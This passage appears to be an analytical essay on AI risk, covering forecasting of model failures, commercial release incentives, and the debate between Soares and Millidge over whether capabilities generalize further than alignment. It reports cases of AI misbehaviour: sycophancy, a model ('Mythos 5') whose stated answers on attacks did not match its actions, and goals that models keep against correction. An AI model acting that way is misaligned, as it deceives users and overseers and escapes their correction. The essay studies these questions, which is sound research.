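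A developer could abuse this argument by claiming to have predicted and prevented any number of failures that never occurred. Unrecorded fixes aren't evidence, but a forecast recorded before the fix and tested on the unfixed model would be. The record of gains may make them look more predictable than they are, because a company can cancel a project with a poor forecast and publish only the forecasts that came true.

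### From investment to deployment

The third premise is about money and incentives. In Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws "de-risk" large models, because a company can estimate what a given improvement will cost before paying for it. The timing of later models is consistent with this. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and a chart in the paper shows that other organizations had announced nine more language models with at least 100 billion parameters by early 2022.

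The same timing would fit imitation of an impressive product. Ganguli and colleagues also list scientific interest and prestige as motives, and neither requires a scaling law. Later events weaken the connection to loss in particular, since the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for much of 2023 to 2025 while the company kept building models and improving them by other means. The premise is more plausible if "predictable performance" includes trends in benchmark scores and revenue, which investors can also extrapolate.

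Some harmful releases result from failures that developers could have foreseen. According to Ganguli and colleagues, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay before examining it properly, and it produced hateful language. They also list false statements and biased comments as problems that developers already knew about but had no robust way to prevent. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but had no required test for it. In such cases, better forecasting would help only if the company were willing to delay a release because of a forecast.

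The argument's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on failures being harder to predict than equally specific gains. A company can decide to build a model based on its predicted average performance, but a single specific failure may harm the people who use it. If the company doesn't wait to learn about specific failures before releasing the model, people may be using it before those failures are known.

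### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a separate argument about what an AI system will try to do in unfamiliar situations. He holds that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning a system's skills will carry over to new situations better than the goals its developers tried to give it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI becomes highly competent far outside its training distribution and its apparent alignment breaks down.

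Soares's reason is that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, while nothing pulls a system's goals toward its developers' goals as strongly. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans became far more capable than their ancestors, but they kept their desires for food and sex and invented condoms instead of adopting leaving descendants as their goal.

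Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models can be small additions to much larger language models and still work well. Human writing discusses values extensively, so a model that learns from it should understand them well. A cautious system can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, while acting effectively under uncertainty is much harder.

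These points support the claim that AI systems will understand human values, but Soares's claim is about whether they will act on them. Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. Mythos 5's answers about attacks, for example, did not match its actions. Millidge acknowledges part of the problem, noting that it isn't fully clear how to instill values in an agent and that an agent trained against a reward model may find the reward model's weak points.

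*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that acting in the world gives a model feedback that corrects mistakes of skill but not mistakes of value. If a model has learned from flawed data that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2, its calculations will stop making sense when it uses this rule to design a bridge, which gives it a reason to find the error. If it has instead learned a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, no calculation fails, and the model will judge whether to change this desire by the values it already has.

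People can supply the missing correction if they notice the problem and still control the system. *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the dispute, tries to reconcile the two sides partly on this basis. Optimists argue that an AI robustly motivated to obey can apply that motivation in many kinds of situations, while pessimists doubt that it has such a motivation. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous or closely supervised the AI will be, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

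The CoinRun agent failed in the way Soares describes, but modest variation in the coin's position was enough to correct its goal, so the failure isn't inevitable in every system. The robot planners don't fully fit either view, because their safety intention improved with size, but much more slowly than their planning ability.

Soares admits that most of the advance evidence the theory predicts has already appeared, so people who are skeptical now may remain so until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and so could AI systems passing some capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but Soares does not specify the thresholds in advance. The theory predicts that alignment will fail but not which goals a system will pursue instead, so even a developer who accepted it would have only a general warning.
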